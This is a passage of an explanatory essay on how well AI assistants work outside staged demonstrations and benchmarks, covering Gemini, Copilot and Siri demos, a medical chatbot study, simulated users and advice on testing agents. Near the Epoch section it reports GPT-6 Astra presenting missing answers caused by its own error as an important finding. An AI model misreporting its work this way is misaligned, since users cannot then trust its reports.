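| Software commands | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 | 124 |
| School maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 | 354 |
| Python functions | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 | 272 |
| Database queries | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 | 104 |
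| Recalling earlier details | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 | 562 |

Condensing the conversation history clearly reduced token use, by up to 72% (on school maths), but it is doubtful that it improved accuracy. The difference in performance across all ten datasets was not statistically significant. On database queries, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but the history stayed almost the same length, which suggests that few conversations were long enough to condense. Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of that gain, and perhaps of the similar gain on Python functions.

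Condensing looked more useful when the researchers added messages unrelated to the task; it then raised accuracy by up to 7 points. It can also do harm. Without the protective rule, the score for table captions fell from 0.18 to 0.09. The second model also uses tokens, but total token use was still lower in long conversations.

The main limitation of this method is that it would begin to work long after the problem appears, since GPT-4o became much less reliable when an instruction was split over only two messages. The mediator described earlier, which rewrites the whole conversation as one request before each answer, recovered over half of GPT-5.2's loss. That is far better evidence of improved accuracy, but the user has to wait for an extra model call every time.

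### Asking before answering

No rewriting can recover a detail that the user never gave. If a customer writes only "Cancel my subscription", the assistant has to guess the date or ask. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of guessing the date correctly, a wrong guess costs the customer €20 in lost service, and answering a question bothers her as much as losing €1 (the figures are invented). Guessing costs her €4 on average, so the assistant should ask. If she wants a draft email instead, and a poor guess about its tone wastes 50 cents' worth of her time, guessing at the same odds costs her 10 cents on average, so the assistant should write the draft without asking.

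Telling a model that it may ask questions isn't enough to make it ask them well. In the sharding experiment, this instruction barely raised GPT-4o's average score. The model has to recognize which detail is missing and judge whether it matters, and that probably takes training on conversations in which asking leads to a better result. Even then, questions help only when the user has the missing information, and the person asking about the library can't tell the assistant that Berg designed it.

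## What do staged product demonstrations leave out?

A company filming a demonstration can avoid most of the problems described so far. It can give the assistant every detail it needs, settle on a wording that works and discard failed runs. A demonstration is staged if the presenter chose or edited the prompts, inputs or takes in this way. Companies rarely publish what they left out, but Google, Microsoft and Apple have each had to explain a well-known demonstration, and reporters have tried some of the same requests themselves.

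### The prompts behind Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google promoted its new Gemini model with a video in which a person shuffles cups, points at a map and holds up a rubber duck while talking to the model. Gemini appears to watch the scene and answer in real time, but Google confirmed to the BBC that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

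*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's blog, describes some of the prompts. Gemini correctly described a photo of an open hand, but it described a photo of a fist as "A person knocking on a wooden door" and interpreted one of two extended fingers as the number two. When Chen put all three photos in one prompt, asked what he was doing and added "Hint: it's a game", Gemini identified the game as rock, paper, scissors.

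The knocking answer is understandable, since a single photo of a fist could show several things. But Chen combined the pictures and added the hint at the same time. He doesn't show Gemini's answer to the three pictures without the hint, so it is unclear how much the hint helped.

The cup game needed more preparation. In the video, Gemini appears to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Chen's prompt numbered the positions from left to right and recorded the ball's place as "empty, empty, ball". It then gave two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the two cups and the ball's new position. Gemini had to work out the third swap itself, and it correctly wrote that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and that the ball was in position 3.

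That is much easier than following a moving ball. The prompt gave the starting position and divided the shuffle into separate swaps, so the model only had to recognize which cups moved and update a short list. Three cups also allow only three swaps, and the examples had used two, so a model that guessed the remaining one would have been right without looking at the pictures. Chen acknowledges that Gemini sometimes gets the cup game wrong, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it, but he doesn't say how often it fails.

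In another scene, the person asks Gemini to think of a game based on a world map, and Gemini appears to invent one in which it gives clues and the player points to a country. But Chen's prompt explains this game in advance and includes a sample round with a wrong guess and a right one. Chen doesn't show the open-ended request being tried, though Google may have tried it, since he covers only some of the prompts.

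Gemini also needed a hint to work out what the rubber duck was made of. It couldn't tell from a photo, but got it right after a typed message explained that the duck squeaks when squeezed. In the video, the person squeezes the duck and remarks on the sound, which makes it look as if Gemini heard the squeak.

### Google's defence

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, said that Google's Gemini video was "completely real," according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. She said that the prompts and replies were real, and that Google had shortened parts and disclosed this in the video's accompanying information. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) reports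 that he also posted a recording in which Gemini answered similar combinations of pictures and text.

This is a reasonable defence of Gemini's capability, since the model did produce these answers and Vinyals could get similar ones again. But the notice under the video mentioned only that delays and replies had been shortened. A careful reader would still have believed that Gemini could watch live video and hold a spoken conversation. Chen's post revealed the real method on launch day, but only to people who went looking for it.

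According to The Decoder, a Google employee complained that the video made impressive results look unrealistically easy to get. That is probably the most useful criticism for a prospective user, because most people wouldn't think to write out the ball's position in a fixed format and give two solved examples before asking where it had gone.

### Repeating Microsoft's Copilot advertisements

Microsoft promised in *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (October 2025) that with its Copilot assistant, "getting something done is as easy as just asking for it". It was describing two features, one that lets people speak to Copilot and Copilot Vision, which analyses what is on their screen.

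Di Benedetto (2025), in *Talking to Windows’ Copilot AI makes a computer feel incompetent*, spent a week trying the requests in Microsoft's advertisements for The Verge:

| Request | In the advertisement | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name the microphone in a video | Correctly named a HyperX QuadCast 2S | Named the previous QuadCast, and on two other occasions a Shure SM7B |
| Give the thrust of the rocket on a slide | Recognized the Saturn V | Didn't recognize it, although "Saturn V" was on the screen |
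| Explain how to get to a cave in a picture | Correctly named Rio Secreto in Mexico, in the longer version | Wrong in all of about 20 tries |

About a third of the answers about the cave explained how to find the picture on the computer, two explained how to open a web browser, and about four gave travel advice for Belize. When Di Benedetto added "Grand Cayman" to the file's name, Copilot gave him instructions for booking a flight to the Cayman Islands. He then renamed the file after crystal caves in New Jersey, and Copilot directed him to a cave there.

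So the name of a file could determine the answer, even though a viewer would assume that Copilot had recognized the cave. Nobody outside Microsoft knows what information Copilot had in the advertisement. The picture was supposedly a frame from a video, but Di Benedetto couldn't find any such video. He also concedes that the cave is hard to identify, since his editor found it only by searching through travellers' photos.

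Di Benedetto's second article, *Microsoft’s holiday Copilot ad is wrapped in empty promises* (2025), tested the company's Christmas advertisement. In one scene, Copilot helps someone synchronize their lights with music on the website of Relecloud, a fictional company. With a real lighting app, Copilot began with the right button but then described buttons that weren't there. When asked to adapt a recipe for six people to feed 14, it calculated that the ingredients needed to be multiplied by about 2.3 but usually converted only a couple of them.

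Microsoft replied that Copilot had given all the responses "at a point in time", and that they had been shortened to fit the advertisement, as is standard practice. It also confirmed that it had created some of the materials, including a set of neighbourhood rules and a photo of an inflatable reindeer. In the advertisement, Copilot reads the rules and tells the owner to move the reindeer off the neighbour's property.

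Di Benedetto showed Copilot the same rules and photo, taken from a screenshot. Copilot found the relevant rule but gave no clear answer on whether the reindeer crossed the line. Its answer may have differed from the one in the demonstration because of an update to Copilot, the quality of the screenshot or ordinary variation between runs. Microsoft also shortened the replies it showed, which might have contributed, because cutting "it may be slightly over the line" from a reply can turn a cautious suggestion into a confident verdict. Outsiders would need the full replies to know whether it did.

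One critic ran these tests informally and tried most of the requests only a few times. The tests are good evidence that the advertised results were hard to reproduce, but they don't establish Copilot's overall failure rate.

One Microsoft advertisement made Copilot look worse than it did in someone else's test. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* describes the November 2025 video, in which the YouTuber Judner Aura asks Copilot how to make the text on his screen bigger. Copilot sends him to a setting that enlarges everything and recommends 150%, which is already selected. He ignores this and picks 200%. Microsoft had not commented when the article appeared.

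Windows Latest then gave Copilot the same prompt. Copilot began with the same menu, but when the tester asked where to click next, it directed him to the accessibility settings, where Windows has a setting that changes only text size. Two runs are too few to show which answer is more common, but they show that a failure in an advertisement is no more representative than a success.

The advertisement also left out the setup. Aura only says "Hey Copilot", but the tester first had to turn on Copilot Vision and choose which window to share. A demonstration can also leave out earlier messages. When Tech Brew (2024) repeated a request for code from an older Copilot advertisement, the reply was a 57-word snippet with little of the detail shown in the advertisement. The character might have given Copilot more information in messages sent before the scene began.

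### Apple's two presentations of a new Siri

In June 2024, Apple presented a version of its assistant Siri that could find information in a user's messages and emails. A presenter asked it when her mother's flight would land. A later television advertisement for the iPhone 16 showed an actor asking for the name of a man she had met at a café. On 7 March 2025, Apple announced that these features would take longer than expected and arrive "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). Apple also withdrew the advertisement.

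Gruber (2025) argued in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* that Apple had shown a concept video rather than a demonstration. He pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the video's features work, although Apple had demonstrated its other new AI features to journalists in person. At one of those sessions, he asked whether a tool that made an email friendlier gave the same result every time. Apple's representative undid the change and ran the tool again, and a few words came out differently. The difference convinced Gruber that the demonstration was live.

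Gruber later noted that the Siri segment cut back to the presenter at every step and never showed a request followed by its result in one shot. 9to5Mac's *Siri vaporware dispute continues, as high-profile commenters hit back at Apple* quotes him as saying that Apple's rules require a feature to be real and possible to film in a single take, even if the finished video contains cuts.

Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, replied in June 2025 that the company had filmed "real working software". He said problems began when people "got off the beaten path", because Siri's users can ask anything and have all kinds of data on their phones. His colleague Greg Joswiak added that the features worked as shown but made too many errors. 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation* asks how many takes the successful answers required.

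Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report of a leaked internal meeting at which an Apple executive said that the technology worked only two-thirds to 80% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each request, a film crew would have had a 96% to 99% chance of getting at least one good answer in three takes. Apple's statements that the software was real and that it wasn't ready can therefore both be true, but they don't prove that the sequence in the film ever ran from start to finish. *What If Siri … Just Worked?* reports that Apple later settled a class-action lawsuit over its marketing of the missing features.

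Apple tried again in June 2026 with Siri AI, which relies on Google's Gemini models. Tsai (2026) reports in *Siri AI Announced* that observers were pleased that the new demonstrations looked slow, and that Gruber thought most were single takes. This time, developers could also try the software immediately.

Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) repeated Apple's three main demonstrations with the reviewer's own questions and data, and found that Siri did about as well in nearly all of them. It found concert tickets, answered follow-up questions about them and set a reminder. It also identified a dessert the reviewer had made for a party, but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month. Outside those demonstrations, it counted two computers in a spreadsheet that listed 49.

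The concert test had begun with a failure. Siri missed an upcoming festival appearance by the first singer the reviewer asked about, so he started over with another singer and a question closer to Apple's. He reported the failure, but if he had published only the second conversation, his readers would have seen a nearly perfect result, as viewers do when a company discards a take.

Another early test found that the same request could get different responses on different attempts. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* describes asking Siri AI to book a restaurant table, a request from the original Siri demonstration of 2010. On some attempts, Siri said that it couldn't make the booking and suggested adding it to the calendar or phoning the restaurant. On others, it added the event to the calendar without being asked and offered to call.

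Siri AI reached the public in September 2026. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the reviewer David Pogue tried 125 requests and came away impressed. The second presentation was a much better guide to the product than the first. But Pogue's experience doesn't vindicate the 2024 film, because the software Apple released is built on different models.

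### What choosing takes can do

Suppose that a demonstration has five steps, and that the assistant gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a clean run is

0.6^5 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%

If the presenter records 20 takes, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.078)^20 ≈ 0.80, or about 80%

The presenter would need an average of about 13 takes to record one without a mistake, which is easily done in an afternoon. Viewers would see no mistakes, but someone who tried the same five steps at home would usually run into at least one.

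Cutting between steps makes it easier still. If the presenter can repeat each step until it works and join the good parts together, no single run has to succeed from start to finish. The table compares this assistant with a better one that gets each step right 95% of the time:

| What the presenter does | Chance of a clean video, 60% per step | Chance of a clean video, 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
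| Shows one take, whatever happens | 8% | 77% |
| Records three full takes and picks the best | 22% | 99% |
| Records 20 full takes and picks the best | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Tries each step up to three times and joins the successes | 72% | Nearly 100% |

Viewers therefore learn much less from a clean video if they don't know how the presenter made it. Suppose a viewer thinks a video is equally likely to show the weaker assistant or the better one. If the video is a single unselected take that goes well, she can be 91% sure that it shows the better one. If the presenter picked it from 20 takes, she can be only 55% sure, which is little more than the 50% she started with.

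The takes recorded for a demonstration aren't fully independent. If a particular word in the prompt misleads the assistant, it may fail in every take. The presenter would then probably change the wording, and the final video wouldn't show the versions that failed.

The same arithmetic shows how an advertiser and a critic could honestly report opposite results for the picture of the cave. If Copilot recognized it 5% of the time, a reviewer who tried 20 times would have a 36% chance of seeing only failures, while a film crew that tried 60 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. These figures are illustrative, because Microsoft hasn't published how many takes it recorded.

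Apple's single-take rule has a similar limit. A demonstration that follows the rule can't be pieced together from separate successes, so it is good evidence of capability. But the weaker assistant in the table would have an 80% chance of producing at least one successful take if the crew filmed 20. The slow, unbroken Siri demonstrations of 2026 showed that the software was real, but people found out how well it worked only by trying it on their own phones with their own questions.

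### When a live demonstration goes wrong

In a live demonstration, presenters can't pick the best of several takes, but the audience still sees only one run. Dots, OpenAI's personal agent for tasks such as email and paperwork, stumbled during a live demonstration around its launch in September 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

Independent reviewers got a better impression. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer found Dots highly capable and intuitive after limited testing. His agent declined a radio show invitation that clashed with his schedule. It also helped him complete an insurance document by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking his budget. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) wrote that he had used his agent more and more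 in the days since the launch.

The stumble on stage is compatible with these results, since even the better assistant in the table would make at least one visible mistake in 23% of live demonstrations. A viewer who rejects a product after one such mistake is relying on as little evidence as one who buys it after a demonstration without mistakes. First impressions from two reviewers are also weak evidence, but they used tasks from their own work, not ones OpenAI chose.

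### Ordinary illustration and misleading edits

The presenters in these cases chose or removed the following:

| What the presenter chose or removed | Example | What viewers can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The fixed format for the cup game | Whether a casual request would work |
| Hints | "It's a game"; the typed note that the duck squeaks | Whether the model could have worked it out alone |
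| Inputs | Google's still frames; Microsoft's invented rules and website | Whether it can cope with live video or someone's own files |
| Set-up and earlier messages | Turning on Copilot Vision; any conversation before the scene | How much the user has to do first |
| Failed takes | The cup games that Gemini got wrong | How often it fails |
| Waiting time | The delays that Google shortened | Whether it is quick enough for a conversation |
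| Follow-ups and full replies | The cuts in the Siri film; Copilot's shortened answers | Whether it hedged or needed correcting |

Some staging is ordinary illustration. A 30-second advertisement can't include every pause, and using an invented company or document protects private information. An edit becomes misleading when it changes what viewers would expect to happen if they made the same request themselves. By that standard, trimming a few seconds of waiting is usually harmless, but replacing live video with selected stills and typed hints is misleading because the model is doing an easier task than the one on screen.

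The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body applied a similar test to Microsoft before the 2025 advertisements appeared. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) concerns website claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software. The division accepted the claims that Copilot could summarize and draft text. It decided that the limitations Microsoft left out didn't affect how people used the product.

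The division was less satisfied with claims that Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a user's data. Copilot's Business Chat couldn't create a document in another program without extra manual steps, and customers might not realize this because Microsoft called everything Copilot. The division recommended that Microsoft disclose such limitations clearly. It also objected to Microsoft's use of a survey where 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive, because the survey measured users' perceptions rather than their actual productivity. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations.

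The later advertisements concerned other Copilot features, so that decision doesn't settle whether they were misleading. But it distinguishes limitations that affect use from those that don't, and having to repeat a request several times or check every answer clearly affects use. Companies can reasonably reply that viewers know advertisements show a product at its best, but without a caption giving the number of takes, viewers can't tell whether they are seeing the best of two or the best of 200.

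## Do good test results carry over to ordinary users?

Most published tests give the model a complete description of the problem and grade its reply directly, but ordinary users have to decide what to tell the assistant and what to do with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference. Three models named a relevant illness in 94.9% of their replies when they received a full description of the case, while people using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of their own answers.

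### Ten medical cases and 1,298 people

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, choosing them to resemble the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten written cases and imagined being the patient. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each case, participants had to choose the right service from five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition that seemed relevant.

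Three doctors wrote the cases and revised them until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case might involve. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from these lists. Software matched the condition names, allowing for misspellings. It made four mistakes in a sample of 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand.

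Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+, a Cohere model that can search the web. The other 301 were a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times, with no person involved:

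| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Relevant condition came up in conversations with participants | Chose the right service, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that the control group named one at most about 48% of the time. It was also more likely to name the most serious conditions. The control group and the people with chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service. The four groups together chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All the groups tended to choose a less urgent service than the patient needed.

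### Is the comparison fair to the participants?

The gap of 60 percentage points in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model that was asked to list every relevant condition may well have named more.

The choice of service is a fairer comparison, because people and models each gave exactly one answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% correct, while people using them got less than 44.2% right. The gap is still at least 12 points, though for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant.

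The comparison with the control group doesn't have this weakness, since everyone answered the same two questions. It is also the more worrying result for anyone offering a chatbot to patients, because their realistic alternative is a web search, not a model given a doctor's summary of the case.

### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations on average, but it appeared in at most 34.5% of the final answers. So at least half of the participants who could have copied down a correct suggestion didn't.

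To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model's replies were likely to cover.

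The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One participant in Britain was given both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example from Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in wording. They may be right, but ordinary variation between runs could also have produced it, and a single pair of conversations isn't enough to tell which did.

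The rest of the loss came from the participants' own choices. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In the participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, barely more than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The study is therefore much stronger evidence about incomplete descriptions and unclear advice than about paraphrasing. Fuller descriptions from users would help, but it seems unreasonable to expect patients to know which symptoms matter. That is why doctors ask about them, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical assistant will need to do the same.

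### Could exams or simulated patients have predicted this?

The researchers also gave the models 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the same illnesses. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. Differences in exam scores between illnesses were also a poor guide to which cases users would find difficult. That last result is less certain because some illnesses had very few questions. Only six were about tinnitus, so a single answer could change the tinnitus score by 17 points.

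Next, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. It was given the full case and told to use plain language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, much better than people did.

However, the simulated patients' 60.7% is also far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. More than half of the 60-point gap therefore appeared without human participants, so careless users cannot account for all of it. Shorter lists may again explain some of the simulated patients' shortfall, but these patients also had to pass information through a conversation.

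The simulation also predicted poorly which cases would cause trouble. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, while real people varied much more. If one case was 30 points easier than another for the simulated patients, it was only about 6 to 10 points easier for people. For naming conditions, how hard a case was for simulated patients was unrelated to how hard it was for people.

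### Do simulated users make assistants look better or worse?

Simulated users usually make assistants look better than real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated and real customers on 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Language models also tended to rate the service more favourably than people did. A developer who uses one model as the customer and another as the judge could therefore get an overly positive result for both reasons.

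Tests can also underestimate how well an agent will do with real users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try the retail tasks from τ-bench. Compared with the results from these people, tests with simulated customers overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated them on the hardest ones. One guess is that real customers notice when an agent is stuck and help it.

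A simulation may match real customers' overall success rate and still be wrong about both the moderate and the hard tasks, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average, as they can with paraphrases.

An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, so two agents with similar scores can't be compared unless they faced the same simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that tests only with simulated customers could therefore miss problems that affect some of its customers more than others.

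Simulation is still useful because it is fast and repeatable, and it can show that a change to an agent broke something. But it can't establish how often the agent would succeed with the public. The simulated user in the sharding experiment has the same limitation.

### Would newer models do better?

The medical study used models from 2024, none built to reason at length before answering. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and they may also ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether ordinary users would benefit. Newer models still do worse when details arrive over several messages, so at least that part of the problem probably remains.

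A more recent trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model with professional users. In Kenya, 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, worked with or without the model's help. They saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show a benefit. The trial also found no sign of harm.

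This is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't contradict the British result. A clinician knows which symptoms to report and can ignore a bad suggestion, and the British participants found both hard. Failures were also so rare that even a useful assistant could have prevented only a few.

### Strong models on real office work

The best evidence about the newest models concerns office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two were roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

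An earlier round in October gave slightly older models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It then had one attempt at each task without human help.

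The score is the share of listed requirements the work met, and Epoch would apply the same list to a human employee. Epoch could hand the task over only if the score were 100%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that "a 65% score is still a failed task", because a manager would reject the work or send it back.

This standard is strict in the same way as pass^k. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Even at 95% per requirement, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. So it is unsurprising that the better model also failed every task. The difference between the models still matters to whoever has to finish the work, because that person would have to fix an average of about four things at 82% and seven at 65%.

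The size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap in a round as small as October's would then probably be real, but it could easily be 5 or 30 points on another set of tasks.

The index had also been a poor guide to small differences in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, but both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. The index may still separate strong models from weak ones, since the open-weight models in that round struggled even with clearly defined tasks. But it isn't precise enough for a buyer to predict which of two leading models will do better at a particular job.

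Some of the failures would be hard to spot in a polished report. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Asking the assistant to check its own work may not catch such mistakes, because Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

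Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the average scores leave out some of the work that models already do well.

### When users can correct the mistakes

Epoch now partly automates those simple charts, even though the model gets them right only "most of the time". This is reasonable because a person who knows what the chart should look like can reject a bad one and ask again. The models had no such help in the test, so the results understate how useful they are to someone who supervises them.

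How much retrying helps depends on whether the user can recognize a bad answer. Suppose that she keeps asking until she gets an answer she accepts, and that each reply has the same independent chance p of being right. Then

odds that the accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × r

Here r is the chance that she accepts a right answer divided by the chance that she accepts a wrong one. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the odds that a chart is right start at 4 to 1. If she accepts every right chart and one wrong chart in ten, r is 10, and the odds that a chart she accepts is right rise to 40 to 1. About 98% of the charts she accepts are then right, and she needs about 1.2 tries on average to get one she accepts.

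The medical participants were in a much weaker position. If they chose only from the conditions that the models suggested, the rise from 34.0% to 38.7% correct corresponds to an r of about 1.2. With the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, an r of 1.2 would raise the share of right answers only to 83%. People who can't judge the answers gain little by asking for more of them, though they might decide to call a doctor if two replies contradict each other.

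Bean and colleagues describe conversations in which some participants without medical training steered a model away from its mistakes. One participant appears to have withheld information on purpose and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever check, but it is risky with a real illness because the withheld information may be the symptom that makes the case urgent.

Once an agent has booked the wrong flight, it is too late to retry, so the customer would have to check the booking before the agent makes it. She can do that fairly easily because she knows where and when she wants to travel. The student would find it harder to check the answer about his headache, since he asked because he didn't know whether the headache was dangerous.

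## How should one test an assistant after a good demonstration?

Suppose a company selling monthly subscriptions has seen a good demonstration of a customer-service agent that can look up accounts, cancel subscriptions and pay refunds. The company needs to know how the agent would handle requests from its own customers. A test with 40 requests is affordable and can reveal a lot, but it can't show that serious failures are rare enough for the agent to work alone.

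### Choosing requests the vendor has not seen

The requests should come from the company's own records, with personal details changed, and the vendor should not see them beforehand. A vendor that has seen them can adjust the agent until it handles those particular requests, much as a presenter can adjust a prompt until it works.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Past failures are useful for finding faults, but they would exaggerate how often the agent fails, which a buyer also wants to know. The company should therefore draw its 40 requests at random. It can add some rare requests where a mistake would be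 serious, such as closing a deceased customer's account, and score them separately.

Two employees should independently write down the right outcome for each request. If they disagree, either the request or the company's policy is unclear, so the agent can't be graded fairly on that request.

### Turning each request into 21 conversations

The company then writes several versions of each request. For a customer who has paid twice, they might be:

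| Version | What the customer writes | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I paid twice in May. Please refund one of the payments." | One refund |
| Paraphrase (one of four) | "two payments went out in may, can i have one back" | One refund |
| Near variant | "I paid in May and again in June. Please refund one of the payments." | No refund, because she owed both |
| Spread over messages | "I have a problem with a payment", then "There are two in May", then "I'd like one of them back" | One refund, after the last message |
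| Follow-up | After the refund: "Are you sure? I can't see it in my bank account." | No second refund, but an explanation of how long the first will take |

Running the original and its four paraphrases three times each gives 15 trials per request, or 600 in all. Running the near variant and the version spread over several messages three times each adds 240. The follow-up needs no new conversations, because testers can send it at the end of the runs in the original wording, after recording the first result. The total is 840 conversations, and testers must restore the customer's account before each one.

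Even a few faulty paraphrases can distort the results. If 2% of them change the request, about 8% of requests will have at least one faulty paraphrase among their four, and a perfect agent would appear to fail about three of the 40 requests. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and people also checked samples of the riskiest changes. A buyer has only 160 paraphrases, so at a minute each, two employees can each check all of them in about three hours. They should write down the right outcome for each paraphrase without looking at the original.

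The test should run the agent with the settings and tools that customers will get. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends matching real conditions as far as is practical. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, lowering the temperature to zero makes it always choose the likelier answer. Its score on that question rises to 100%, but customers using the original setting would still get the right answer only 60% of the time.

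If a conversation costs 20 cents, the model use for this test comes to €168. Staff time will probably cost more, since writing and checking the versions takes 20 hours at half an hour per request. (These figures are invented.) IMDA suggests saving money by running everything once and repeating only a subset, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. The company should also repeat some requests that went well. If it reruns only the failures, some will succeed by luck, but it won't find out which of the original successes were lucky too.

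In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer admits suspecting that failed tests need retrying. A retry can help diagnose a fault, but if a successful retry counts as a pass, the test measures whether the assistant succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) rather than in all of them (pass^k).

### How many successes are enough?

Before paying for the full test, the company could try ten of the requests once each. Suppose that all ten succeed. If the agent's true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)^10. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

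f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

In other words, an agent that fails 26% of customers would still get through ten trials without a failure one time in 20. More successes lower the limit, but slowly:

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

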